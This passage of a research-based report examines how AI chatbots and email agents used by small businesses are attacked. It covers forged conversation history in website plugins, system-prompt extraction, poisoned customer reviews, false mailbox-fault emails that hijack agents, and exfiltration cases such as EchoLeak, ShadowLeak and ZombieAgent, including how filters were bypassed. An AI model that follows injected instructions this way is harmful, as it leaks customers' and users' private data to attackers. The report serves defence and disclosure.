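The builders Zhang and colleagues interviewed often accepted responsibility for risks at first, then passed it on to the companies that supplied their models and platforms. This is the nearest evidence for the idea that builders treat a known vendor's name as security approval. But vendors may leave the risk with the customer. When Zenity reported its attack to Cursor, Cursor replied that the issue was known and advised changing the filter settings. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the business-software company ServiceNow called a risky feature of its agents "as designed" and left it on by default. The result can go unchecked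 even when both sides act in good faith, because the builder trusts the vendor's judgment and the vendor trusts the builder to choose safe settings.

Something similar happens inside companies. Zhang and colleagues summarise a study by Naji and colleagues (2025) in which product managers knew about security but assumed that developers or security experts would deal with it. The study was not about support agents, but it is reasonable to guess that a marketing manager with a new chatbot would make the same assumption. A marketing manager probably knows less about security than a product manager and may have no developers on the project.

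The German team's answers are consistent with this. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked what would have to change for the team to adopt threat modelling. The team wanted templates and short training sessions, which would address a lack of knowledge, but also clear ownership and a link to the ticket system where they already tracked their work. They had just read an explanation of the threats to their own system and did not expect it to be enough on its own.

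Responsibility can also lapse when an approved product gains new features. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, companies found agents they had not known about in several places, including subscription software with built-in automation. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, since some of those companies may have had no review rule for a new feature to bypass. Where a company does have a rule, its wording matters. The furniture retailer's administrator checked that the vendor was on the approved list, and it was. A rule requiring review whenever software gained the ability to read customers' messages or change their records would have covered the new agent, whoever made it.

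### Savings on the first day

An agent's benefits are easy to measure, but an afternoon spent looking for attacks saves no measurable time. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of practitioners with deployed agents cited higher productivity as a reason for building them, and 72% cited fewer hours of human work. The interviewed teams commonly measured the gain by timing the task with and without the agent. If each of the lamp shop's 80 emails takes five minutes to answer, the agent saves nearly seven hours on its first day.

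Zhang and colleagues found that people working alone also put functionality before security and had little time or money for both. Most of the technology leaders in EY's survey put speed first too, which suggests that a larger budget does not change these priorities. Vendors are also in a hurry, according to Aaron Costello, the researcher who reported the ServiceNow feature. He told AdExchanger that AI is such a "hype train" that its security implications almost don't matter to people. His employer, AppOmni, sells security checks for this kind of software, so he has an interest in saying this, but his account agrees with what the builders report.

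Ignorance of the risk becomes a weaker explanation as warnings spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's list of the main risks in applications built on language models, published on 4 August, ranked prompt injection first for the third time in a row. Recorded incidents remain relatively few, as the title indicates, and a busy owner who knows both facts could reasonably give more weight to the low number of incidents. The number may be low because few attackers have tried, or because victims have not noticed. When an agent sends one customer's details to a stranger, the only trace may be an ordinary-looking reply in the "Sent" folder.

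Huaman and colleagues (2021) found the same judgment among small and medium-sized companies, which took few precautions because they thought a targeted attack unlikely. A course on prompt injection would not change that judgment, but a safer default might, because it takes up none of the builder's time. If the no-code platform had given the lamp shop's agent access only to the email it was answering, the owner would have had to do extra work to connect the whole mailbox.

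## What goes wrong in chatbot plugins on small businesses' websites?

Suppose the lamp shop also adds a chatbot plugin to its product pages. The plugin's developer has already decided where to store each conversation, which text from the site goes into the knowledge base, and what to put in the standard system prompt. The owner will probably keep these defaults. Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined whether such defaults were safe in 17 plugins. In eight, a visitor could forge messages that the model would treat as the business's own. Fifteen could mix customers' reviews into the text the chatbot relies on.

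### Which plugins, and how many websites

The researchers searched the WordPress marketplace for "ChatGPT Chatbot" and got 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, wrote articles instead of chatting, could not use a site's own data or would not run on their test site, which left seven. Through search engines and comparison articles, they found ten more, mostly paid services that work on any website. They left out enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they consider generally less prone to these flaws, but they did not test that assumption.

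Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code, so the researchers could search Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for sites that use them. In the August 2024 snapshot, 10,417 of 38.3 million registered domains had a trace of one of the 17 plugins. By April 2025 the number had risen 68%, to 17,474. The sites include those of local governments, universities and international airports, although only 7.5% of the August sites were among the million most popular on the web.

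Not every site with a trace in its code had a working chatbot. In September 2024 the researchers visited 200 of the sites at random. Of these, 195 were online and 180 still had the trace, but only 125 had a chatbot that answered. At that rate, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot. The search also missed every chatbot built with plugins other than the 17 it covered, so it doesn't measure how many small businesses have one.

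### Conversation history that a visitor can rewrite

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so the plugin has to supply the previous conversation each time the visitor writes. Nine of the plugins stored this history where visitors could not alter it. The other eight left some or all of it in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with every new message, and none checked that it was genuine.

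Anyone with some knowledge of web development can change what a browser sends. On the lamp shop's site, a visitor could insert a reply in which the chatbot had already agreed to do something it should refuse. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged system messages, which would help an attacker because the model is trained to rank system messages above a customer's. The owner would be unlikely to notice, because none of the eight plugins' dashboards showed any sign of forgery. Together these plugins ran on about 8,000 of the August sites.

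This weakness also occurs outside small plugins. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) says that AI systems are commonly designed to rely on conversation history supplied by the user's side.

Kaya and colleagues used the flaw to collect system prompts from live websites. They chose 300 sites at random from the users of the most popular plugin, which they call P1. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of the sites. A forged system message raised this to 56%, and a forged message from the chatbot to 55%. In total, they obtained prompts from 219 sites, or 73%. They had no original prompts for comparison, so they counted a reply as a success if it had at least three sentences that looked like a deployer's instructions. Most of these replies closely matched templates that P1's developer or others had published, so the models probably did not make them up.

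A plain request is a weak baseline, however, because an attacker who cannot forge history would try something cleverer. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports a test of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, in which software submitted hostile queries as an ordinary user. It obtained the system prompt from 1,064 of them, or 89%. Those applications are not website plugins, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the 1% figure probably understates how often a persistent visitor could succeed without forging anything.

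### Customer reviews in the knowledge base

A plugin that crawls a lamp shop's site copies the customer reviews along with the product descriptions. When a customer later asks about a brass lamp, the model may receive a review together with the shop's own text. Kaya and colleagues confirmed on test pages that 15 of the 17 plugins could collect text written by strangers.

A forged history affects only the attacker's own conversation, but a hostile review can affect every customer who asks about the product until someone removes the review. The review would be hard to find because only two of the 15 plugins log the text the chatbot retrieved.

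To find out how often this happens on real sites, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with working P1 chatbots. Customers could post reviews or comments at 41 of them, and 36 displayed these on their product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots up to five questions about customers' complaints, and 13 of them, more than a third, gave specific details from the reviews.

With a sample of 100 shops, the true share among P1's e-commerce users could plausibly be from 7% to 21%. It may be towards the upper end or higher, since several chatbots refused to discuss customers and five questions will not bring up every review. The researchers posted nothing themselves, so their result shows that strangers' words reach the model at these shops, not that anyone has attacked them. *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reported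 one poisoned site among 28, but that sample is too small to estimate how common poisoning is.

Most of the plugins also gave the retrieved text the wrong label. Only one of the 15 used the low-ranking "tool" label, and seven inserted the text as a system message. In April 2025 those seven ran on about 12,900 of the 17,474 sites (nearly three-quarters), where a retrieved review would have reached the model as though the site's owner had written it. The label counts are less certain than the others because, for most of the paid plugins, the researchers could not see the label directly and had to question the chatbot about it.

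### What owners wrote and which tools they turned on

Of the 219 system prompts that Kaya and colleagues collected, about three-quarters closely followed a published template, and 31% were exact copies. When owners edited the template, they usually gave the chatbot a name, adjusted its tone or added the business's address. About 97% of the prompts included an instruction to decline questions outside the chatbot's job. About 5% included an instruction to collect personal details such as names or contact information, which then go to the model provider and are visible to the plugin company. The researchers think many owners would not foresee this privacy problem.

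An attacker who has read P1's templates knows roughly what instructions most of its chatbots were given. The templates also let P1's developer improve the instructions of thousands of future chatbots by rewriting a few paragraphs.

Few chatbots could do more than talk. P1 introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers found 144 chatbots with at least one, about 2% of the sites that used the plugin. The most common were web search (43 chatbots) and the appointment service Calendly (40). Ten could post notices to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and 42 had custom tools written for the business. Information that P1 leaked in its web pages and traffic suggested that these custom tools could look up orders, access databases and recover passwords, among other things. The researchers did not test them, because doing so could have changed real records. Their experiments therefore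 cover the milder tools and don't show how well the more dangerous ones would withstand attacks.

### What stricter prompts stopped

For those experiments, Kaya and colleagues built their own chatbot using 35 product pages from a company that sells reusable water bottles. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts. The loosest prompt was based on a template found at 36% of the sites. A stricter one, based on a template found at 33%, forbade tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role. The strictest also explicitly banned programming.

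One attack tried to make the sales chatbot write a short computer program. This kind of misuse doesn't harm customers, but it gives the attacker free use of a commercial model while the site owner pays for each answer. Another attack targeted the Slack tool, which the chatbot was supposed to use to post a notice in one channel when a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post their own link in a channel that the whole company reads, as someone might do to trick staff into visiting a malicious site.

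The researchers ran each combination ten times. The table shows the average attack success rate across models for each kind of message that carried the attack.

| Attack and system prompt | Ordinary visitor message | Forged chatbot message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, loosest prompt | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Programming, stricter prompt | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Programming, banned by name | 0% | 15% | 24% |
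| Slack misuse, loosest prompt | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Slack misuse, stricter prompt | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Slack misuse, programming banned by name | 37% | 71% | 60% |

The last column covers only the five OpenAI models, since the others accept a single system message.

Stricter prompts clearly helped against the programming request. Even the loosest prompt blocked it in ordinary messages on nearly every model, and the other two blocked it on all of them. Forged messages succeeded much more often. Kaya and colleagues put the success rate at 25–100% when a plugin breaks the boundaries between roles and 0–25% when it keeps them. The averages in the table extend slightly below the first range because a forged chatbot message succeeded only 15% of the time against the strictest prompt.

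The researchers also state that forgery makes attacks three to eight times as effective. This multiple is harder to interpret than the success rates because it depends on the baseline. With the stricter prompt, forged system messages produced a program 62% of the time and ordinary messages never did, so no multiple can be calculated despite the large difference.

Stricter prompts gave no protection against misuse of the Slack tool. An ordinary message, with no forgery, led to misuse in 37% or 38% of runs under each of the three prompts. A business's choice of model mattered far more than the wording of its prompt. Such messages worked every time on all three Google models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but almost never on the other seven models.

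This is probably because the stricter rules covered a different problem. A ban on unrelated tasks rules out programming, for example, but posting a notice was part of this chatbot's job. The attacker changed only the notice's content and destination. The tool's own instructions governed both, and the researchers had left those instructions close to P1's defaults. The tool also let the model post to any channel. If its code had fixed the channel, the attacker could not have sent the notice to the whole company.

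Forged messages succeeded more often against the Slack tool when the prompt was stricter. Much of the rise in the last column came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which went from resisting almost all of these messages to resisting none. Five models are too few to conclude that strict prompts make tools less safe in general.

### What a hostile review could do

In another experiment, a customer asks about a bottle, and the plugin retrieves a review written by an attacker. The review contains instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. When Kaya and colleagues appended the retrieved text to the system prompt, as several real plugins do, the attack succeeded in 28–41% of runs on average, depending on the prompt and formatting. When they gave the text the correct "tool" label instead, the attack succeeded in 6–13%. Some of the more capable models were the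 most vulnerable when the text was in the system prompt, probably because they follow instructions there more faithfully.

Correct labels reduced the problem but did not remove it. If the review misled a shop's chatbot 10% of the time, about five of every 50 customers who asked about that bottle would see links to a competitor.

A more skilled attacker would probably do better. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. The researchers hid a command in a web page telling agents to upload a secret file, and gave agents the page with its correct "tool" label. The command succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, it succeeded 56–70% of the time.

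This is consistent with the finding that labels matter, because Kaya and colleagues changed the label and kept the wording much the same, while Ye and colleagues changed the style and kept the label. Both changes had large effects. A plugin that corrects its labels should therefore stop many crude attacks, but its developer should not assume that it will stop a carefully written one. Kaya and colleagues did not try to find the best possible attack, and some blunter wordings they tried on a small scale worked up to four times as well as their main one.

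The 11 models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may resist these particular messages better. But a small business may not benefit, because its chatbot may keep using the model the owner first selected. In the spot check of 200 sites, two chatbots had stopped working because the provider had retired their model and nobody had chosen another.

### What the researchers proposed and what developers fixed

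Plugin developers can fix the forged-history flaw by storing the conversation on a server, or by digitally signing each genuine message and rejecting any unsigned one. Kaya and colleagues also suggest OpenAI's Threads feature, which stored the history with the model provider. That advice is now out of date, because the service that included Threads closed on 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. Developers who relied on it have had to move to another service and decide again where to store the history.

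The researchers reported the flaw to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024. Four replied within three days. By December, P1's developer had moved message handling to a server and replaced the default prompts with stricter ones that forbid programming, likely because users had complained of abuse. This fix covered about half of the affected sites. The developer of P2, the most popular WordPress plugin in the study, replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages" and added a warning to the logs. The researchers report no fix from the other six. In April 2025, the seven plugins that remained vulnerable ran on about 5,700 sites.

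The researchers also told the makers of P1 and P2 about the risk from reviews, but neither had acted on it by publication. The paper identifies the plugins only as P1 to P17, so the lamp shop's owner could not look up her own in it. She could ask a developer to check what her visitors' browsers send with each message.

Kaya and colleagues doubt that plugin developers will adopt the stronger defences in the research literature, which take more engineering and cost more to run. They built two cheaper ones. The first, UGCBuster, detects user-generated content, such as reviews and comments, on a web page. It groups the page's text by its position in the code and uses a language model to identify the groups that show signs of having been written by visitors, such as usernames and timestamps. The site owner can then keep those parts out of the knowledge base. On three pages from each of ten online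 shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. Covering 200 product pages would cost the lamp shop about $10.

The other defence has a language model rewrite the tool's instructions to include rules against misuse, such as using only the preconfigured channel. This reduced attack success by 40–75%, which is useful for a defence so easy to apply, but at least a quarter of the previously successful attacks still worked. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that neither defence had been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

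No independent team appears to have repeated the measurements. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a later paper on assistants that manipulate customers on the owner's behalf, cites the count of 10,000 websites without checking it. More recent evidence about chatbot plugins comes mainly from public records of individual software flaws and concerns older kinds of mistakes.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has published records of security flaws in three chatbot plugins. *CVE-2026-16773* (INCIBE, 2026) describes a flaw in the WordPress plugin WPBot that let strangers send full chat transcripts, with customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, to any address they chose. *CVE-2026-15241* (INCIBE, 2026) describes a chatbot for the online-shop software WooCommerce that let anyone run requests at the site owner's expense and, if an optional feature was on, read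 the knowledge base. The plugin in *CVE-2026-1336* (INCIBE, 2026) let strangers view, change or delete the key that connects it to ChatGPT.

None of these attacks involves fooling a language model. At least two of the plugins failed to check whether the person making a request was allowed to make it. Kaya and colleagues had found similar faults, including a plugin on more than 130 sites that exposed the owner's OpenAI key to every visitor. The two most popular WordPress plugins in their study each already had more than ten public records of ordinary web flaws, yet the unchecked conversation history went unnoticed for nearly two years.

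## How can a single email take over an agent that reads the inbox?

Most of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues found could only chat. An agent connected to a mailbox can usually search, send and delete messages, and the mailbox contains both emails from strangers and years of private correspondence.

Other services also use an inbox to check who someone is. If the lamp shop's owner forgets the password to her web store, the store emails her a link, and anyone who can read that email can set a new password. A stranger can make the store send the link by entering the shop's email address on the store's login page. Wu and colleagues therefore call email accounts the "root of trust for digital identity".

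Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which an instruction hidden in an email led Anthropic's browser agent to run an attacker's code. This was enough to take over the user's accounts. One account at risk was on Claude.ai, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), because users can log in through an emailed link without a password. Anyone who read the login email could enter the account and might also reach the Gmail, Slack or GitHub accounts connected to it.

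Meta's agent Muse has a filter meant to block access to one-time passcodes in email. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that Meta paid $90,000 to a researcher who bypassed the filter with specially formatted text. Meta says it has fixed the weakness.

### Where the attacker's text enters

At each step, an email agent's context combines the system prompt, the user's request, the mail retrieved so far and the tools. The attacker in the study by Wu and colleagues knows only the victim's email address and has no password or access to the mail server. They cannot change the system prompt, the request or the tools. They can only add to the retrieved mail, by sending an email and waiting for the agent to retrieve it.

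Wu and colleagues describe what happens next in two steps:

Eₜ = Φ(Cₜ)

aₜ = π(P, I, Mₜ, Eₜ, Ω)

Eₜ is the model's estimate of the mailbox's current state, such as whether it is full or unable to send, and aₜ is the action the model then takes. The model infers Eₜ from its context rather than receiving it from the mail service, and an attacker may have written part of that context. A hostile email can therefore influence the action both directly and by changing Eₜ.

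Such conclusions are often reasonable, because real mail servers report failed deliveries by email, and a human assistant also learns about problems from messages in the inbox. But a human who doubts a notice can check the account settings. Wu and colleagues found that the software behind email agents checks whether a tool request is well formed and permitted, but not whether an email's description of the mailbox is accurate.

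### Open commands and false fault reports

The researchers tested this by building email agents on four popular frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and running each on six models. The attacker had four goals: to obtain private mail, send phishing messages to the victim's contacts, make the agent tell its user something false, and clutter or delete mail. The researchers wrote five messages for each combination of goal and model and tried each message on all four frameworks, for a total of 480 trials of each kind of attack.

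| Kind of message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Open command, in four standard forms | 4.58–8.13% |
| Command composed freely by a language model | 14.38% |
| The same, in the tone of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| Command refined by automated search, three methods | 5.00–33.13% |
| False report of a mailbox fault | 73.54% (353 of 480) |

The false report imitates a technical notice and presents the attacker's goal as the repair. An open command competes with the system prompt and the model's safety training, but a false fault report keeps the model's job the same and changes what it seems to require. A temp at the lamp shop would probably refuse a note asking for copies of customers' letters. She might comply with a notice, apparently from the mail provider, saying that no mail will go out until she completes a certain step, because she would think she was helping the shop.

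The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the message. Without the fault, the success rate fell to 23.13%, close to that of a command in an administrator's tone. Without the passage linking the fault to the requested action, it fell to 40.42%. So official-sounding language achieves little by itself, and the false claim about the mailbox accounts for most of the attack's success. Two annotators also read the models' written reasoning in all 353 successful attacks and found that the model had accepted the fault as real every time. This is weaker evidence, since the annotators were looking for that pattern and a model's stated reasoning may not be what caused its action.

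The attack success rate ranged from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-5.2 at 72.5%. Newer models may do better, but the attacks succeeded more than half the time against all six models tested.

The 480 trials contain only 120 different messages, each tried on four frameworks. If the results for one message tend to agree across frameworks, the evidence is closer to 120 independent trials, and the margin of error is about eight points either way, which is small compared with the gap between 74% and 33%. The gap may be exaggerated because the automated methods refined their commands against older open models, mainly versions of Vicuna, and the researchers then sent the finished messages to newer models. An attacker who could refine commands against the actual target would probably do better.

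In 48 of the 127 failed attacks, the model questioned whether the fault was real or did not accept the proposed repair. It refused outright in 16 cases and asked for confirmation or further authorisation in 12. The other 51 failures had little to do with caution. In some, the agent completed only part of the sequence, used the wrong tool or lacked a permission that the attack needed.

Undisguised commands can also work when the requested action is harmless. In Insinuator's *stealing emails via prompt injections* (2025), security researchers tried several sophisticated injections on Shortwave, an email program with a built-in AI assistant, without success. They then emailed a plain request to include the word "duck" in the summary, and the assistant did. Their messages first had to get past Google's spam filter.

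Spam filters look for signs of fraud aimed at people, such as suspicious links or requests for passwords. A message written for an agent may contain neither. Wu and colleagues ran their 120 false fault reports through four widely downloaded spam and phishing classifiers, which flagged 5% to 9% of the reports. The classifiers were free models, so the result doesn't show how well a commercial filter would perform.

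### All 63 applications

The researchers then attacked finished applications. They found 104 candidates on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face and kept the 63 that they could connect to a test mailbox and run. Fifty of these were maintained products, with numbered releases and an official website or documentation. In 57 of the 63, the agent could search, send and delete emails without asking its user to confirm each action.

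This time the attacker tried to obtain a private email from the mailbox. Wu and colleagues attacked every application with each of the six models on Gmail, then repeated the attack with GPT-5.2 on up to ten mail services. They report success in all 870 instances. Both sets include the attacks with GPT-5.2 on Gmail, so the instances cover 807 different combinations of application, model and mail service.

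"All" here includes successes that took more than one attempt. The researchers counted the attempts needed for the first success, which averaged 1.84 across models and 1.89 across mail services. On Gmail, 378 successes took 696 attempts, so a single email worked about 54% of the time. That is lower than the 77% success rate for the same goal in the controlled trials, but an attacker can send a second email with almost no effort.

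Six of the applications require the user to confirm sensitive operations, yet Wu and colleagues count them as hijacked too. Their test for this goal requires the private email to arrive in the attacker's inbox, and they do not explain how it got there without the user's consent. The result is more convincing for the 57 applications that ask for no confirmation.

Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors, the makers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. Twenty-two acknowledged it, including all four framework makers, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws). None of the flaws with a CVE number had been fixed when the paper appeared, so the researchers withheld the numbers, and a business can't yet look up whether its email agent has one of these flaws.

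### Checking the mailbox instead of the message

The paper also tests existing defences against the false fault reports. Without any defence, the attack's success rate was 73.54%. Warnings in the prompt and markers around untrusted content left it between 71% and 73%, while a warning written specifically about mailbox faults lowered it to 61%. Detectors that use a language model to inspect incoming email left it at about 70%, perhaps because real fault notices look much like the false ones.

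Defences that examined the agent's actions did better. AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's reasoning and proposed action with the user's goal, reduced the rate to 37.5%. Progent, which limits tool calls to those the task needs, reduced it to 26.7%. Neither checks whether the fault exists, so an attack can still succeed if the proposed action is permitted and seems relevant.

Wu and colleagues built a prototype, EmailStateGuard, that adds the missing check. When an email's claim about the mailbox would lead to an action, ordinary software checks the claim with the mail provider. For example, if the claim is that the mailbox is full, the software looks up how much storage is in use. It then checks whether the tool, the recipient and the scope of the action fit the user's task, because a full mailbox would not justify sending its contents to a stranger. None of the 480 attacks succeeded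 against the prototype.

The same team designed the attack and the defence, however, and did not adapt the attack to the new check. An attacker who knew about the check could stop mentioning mailbox faults and try a different pretext. The paper also does not report how often the prototype blocks legitimate work, or how much each half of the check contributes. The second half would be harder to apply at the lamp shop, where no one types a request for each run, because the software could compare the action only with the owner's general instructions.

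### How data leaves without a click

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent usually emailed the private data to the attacker. Researchers attacking large vendors' assistants have often used links and images to send the data out instead.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher discovered in February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in invisible characters. The data left only when the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

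Aim Security found an attack on the same product, called EchoLeak, that doesn't need the user to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack in steps. An outsider sends an email, and Copilot later retrieves it along with the organisation's own documents. Copilot follows the instructions in the email, collects other data and encodes it into a web request that the attacker can observe. The request goes out when Copilot's answer appears on the user's screen, just as a web page loads its images.

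One defence is to load images only from trusted domains, but it is hard to choose those domains safely. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) summarises an attack on the email program Superhuman, which allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there that saves whatever text it receives. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a hostile email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. PromptArmor, the security firm that published the attack, found similar weaknesses in two sister products. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

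The security company Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report and can search the user's Gmail. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a hostile email made the agent find an employee's name and address in the inbox and use its own browsing tool to send them to an outside server. The attack did not involve the user's screen. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it. Radware also found no limit on which web addresses the agent could open, although OpenAI restricted the sources of images.

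Radware's early attempts failed, like the open commands in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The agent recognised and blocked a direct request to send personal details to an outside address. It accepted later versions of the request, but treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The version that worked presented the transfer as a routine company procedure and disguised the data so that nothing looked personal to the software handling the web request. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran.

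OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses, so it could no longer attach data to a link. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this rule. The attacker supplies a set of complete links, and the agent conveys data by which ones it opens. Choosing one of N links conveys up to log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight links, even if the agent copies each address exactly. A rule about the form of links can't prevent this while the attacker supplies them. The agent would have to be blocked from contacting the attacker's server.

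Radware also extended the attack so that the hostile email could make ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox. The attacker's server would then send the same email to each address. A separate attack, which required the user to share a hostile file, planted a standing instruction in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering any later message, even in a new chat. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connected account in the same chat, but not from using a connected account after using its memory.

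Salt Labs, a security research group, connected Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, to Gmail and sent it an email with a hidden command. Manus warned its user that the email was malicious, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. However, the researchers concluded that Manus had been trying to follow the command and that a separate safeguard had interrupted it. They then disguised harmless code in an obscure encoding. While trying to decode the email, Manus ran the code on its own server, and it warned the user only afterwards. The researchers did not use the attack to take any data.

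### Fixes and victims

| Case | Furthest result demonstrated | Fix | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Copilot sends out data from beyond the hostile email | Microsoft fixed its hosted service | Microsoft knows of none |
| ShadowLeak | Deep Research sends out personal details from Gmail | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report | None detected |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT leaks inbox data; with a hostile file, it keeps leaking in later chats | OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the report | Radware reports none |
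| Manus | The agent runs the researchers' harmless code | Salt Labs says the flaw is resolved | TechRadar reports none |

Some descriptions of these cases suggest more harm than the evidence supports. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the attack the first "real-world" zero-click exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a product that businesses were using, but the attack was a controlled demonstration. Severity scores are also easy to misread, because they rate what a flaw would allow, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

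One source, OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), says that data theft had already occurred before ZombieAgent was fixed. But the claim comes from a summary labeled as AI-generated, and Radware, which found the flaw, describes only its own demonstrations. The claim is probably a misreading of those demonstrations.

Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT Deep Research zero-click vulnerability fixed by OpenAI* (2025) says that OpenAI patched ShadowLeak before anyone detected real-world abuse, but it is hard to say how much the lack of known victims proves. A company can't log requests that another company's servers make, so the victim's own logs would not have shown the theft. OpenAI was in the best position to detect it. Radware's technical point about the logs is sound, though the company sells protection for AI agents and has reason to stress how invisible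 such attacks are.

The fixes also have limits. ZombieAgent exploited much the same weakness as ShadowLeak less than two months after OpenAI had fixed the earlier attack. OpenAI has not explained how it fixed the second one, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, so outsiders can't judge whether a third version would work. Strict technical limits reliably stop some attacks, but vendors under competitive pressure often loosen them because they make the product less useful, according to Zenity in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

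### A small firm's own automation

The lamp shop's owner combined the tools herself, so she can't count on a vendor's fix like the one that closed EchoLeak. The closest evidence for a firm like hers comes from the 63 applications Wu and colleagues tested, particularly if a developer builds the firm's agent on a framework like LangChain. They did not test no-code platforms, and the lamp shop's agent may be harder or easier to take over than the applications they tested.

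The lamp shop's agent can leak data through its replies, because its job is to write back to whoever sent the email. If a hostile message gets it to search the mailbox for other customers' addresses, it can include the results in its reply. The attacker doesn't need a hidden image or a cleverly chosen link. Some of the routes used in the Copilot and ChatGPT attacks don't exist at the shop. For example, its agent has no browser, so it could not have leaked data the way Deep Research did.

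An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a user to start the shop's agent, which runs as soon as a message arrives. Deep Research read the hostile email only after its user had asked for a report. The shop's agent then replies, so the attacker can see how the attempt went. If a false fault report worked 54% of the time, as in the Gmail tests, three emails would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. Even the weakest open command, which worked 4.58% of the time, would reach 90% after about 50 emails, or roughly seven a day for a week. These figures treat the attempts as independent, so an attacker who never changes the wording may need more emails.

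A firm can reduce the danger by letting the model summarise mail but not send it, though an attacker can still distort what the owner reads. ReversingLabs reports that, in a laboratory test, the security company Forcepoint hid text in an email that changed an unguarded system's summary with no sign of tampering. In Wu and colleagues' trials, deceiving the user was the most successful of the four attacks, with a 79% success rate, and it needs no permission to send or delete anything. A shop owner who pays invoices from a summary could lose money even if the agent can only summarise.

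Warning the agent about phishing may help, but not enough to rely on. The security company Varonis tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that firms can run themselves, using two models and both ordinary and phishing-aware instructions. In *AI Email Agent Susceptible to Classic Phishing Tactics*, Bansal reports that the agent sent passwords and customer records to outside addresses, and that it still leaked some data with the phishing-aware instructions. The messages resembled those that fool employees, and Bansal blames the agent's broad access and its poor checks on who was asking.

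## Why do support agents act for the wrong person?

A support agent can give one customer's data to someone else even if nobody fools the model. If its tools accept an email address as proof of identity, a stranger only has to supply the customer's address. In April and May 2026, a missing check in Instagram's account recovery let outsiders into as many as 20,225 accounts.

### Identifying, authenticating and authorizing a customer

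When the customer with the cracked lampshade emails the lamp shop, the shop has to establish which customer the email is about (identification), whether the sender is that customer (authentication), and whether that customer may have the $89 credit she is asking for (authorization).

The shop's order tool identifies a customer by matching her email address to an order, then skips authentication. The address works as an identifier because it is unique and she gives it out freely, but it doesn't prove who is writing, since every shop she has bought from knows it. Authorization is only partly in place, because the cap on each credit code is the only limit that ordinary software enforces.

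Without authentication, the agent becomes a confused deputy, meaning it uses its own access to order records on behalf of anyone who writes in. Security researchers have known about this weakness for decades, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta AI hands over high profile Instagram accounts to hackers*. One remedy is to have ordinary software authenticate the customer and limit each tool call to that customer's rights. A request for someone else's order then fails, whatever the model outputs.

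### Why a convincing story is not proof

A support employee may let a caller into an account because the story sounds right. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that AI bots are just as eager to help and just as easy to trick.

A piece of evidence E should count only to the extent that the account's owner is likelier to produce it than an impostor is:

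odds of owner after E = odds before E × P(E | owner) / P(E | impostor)

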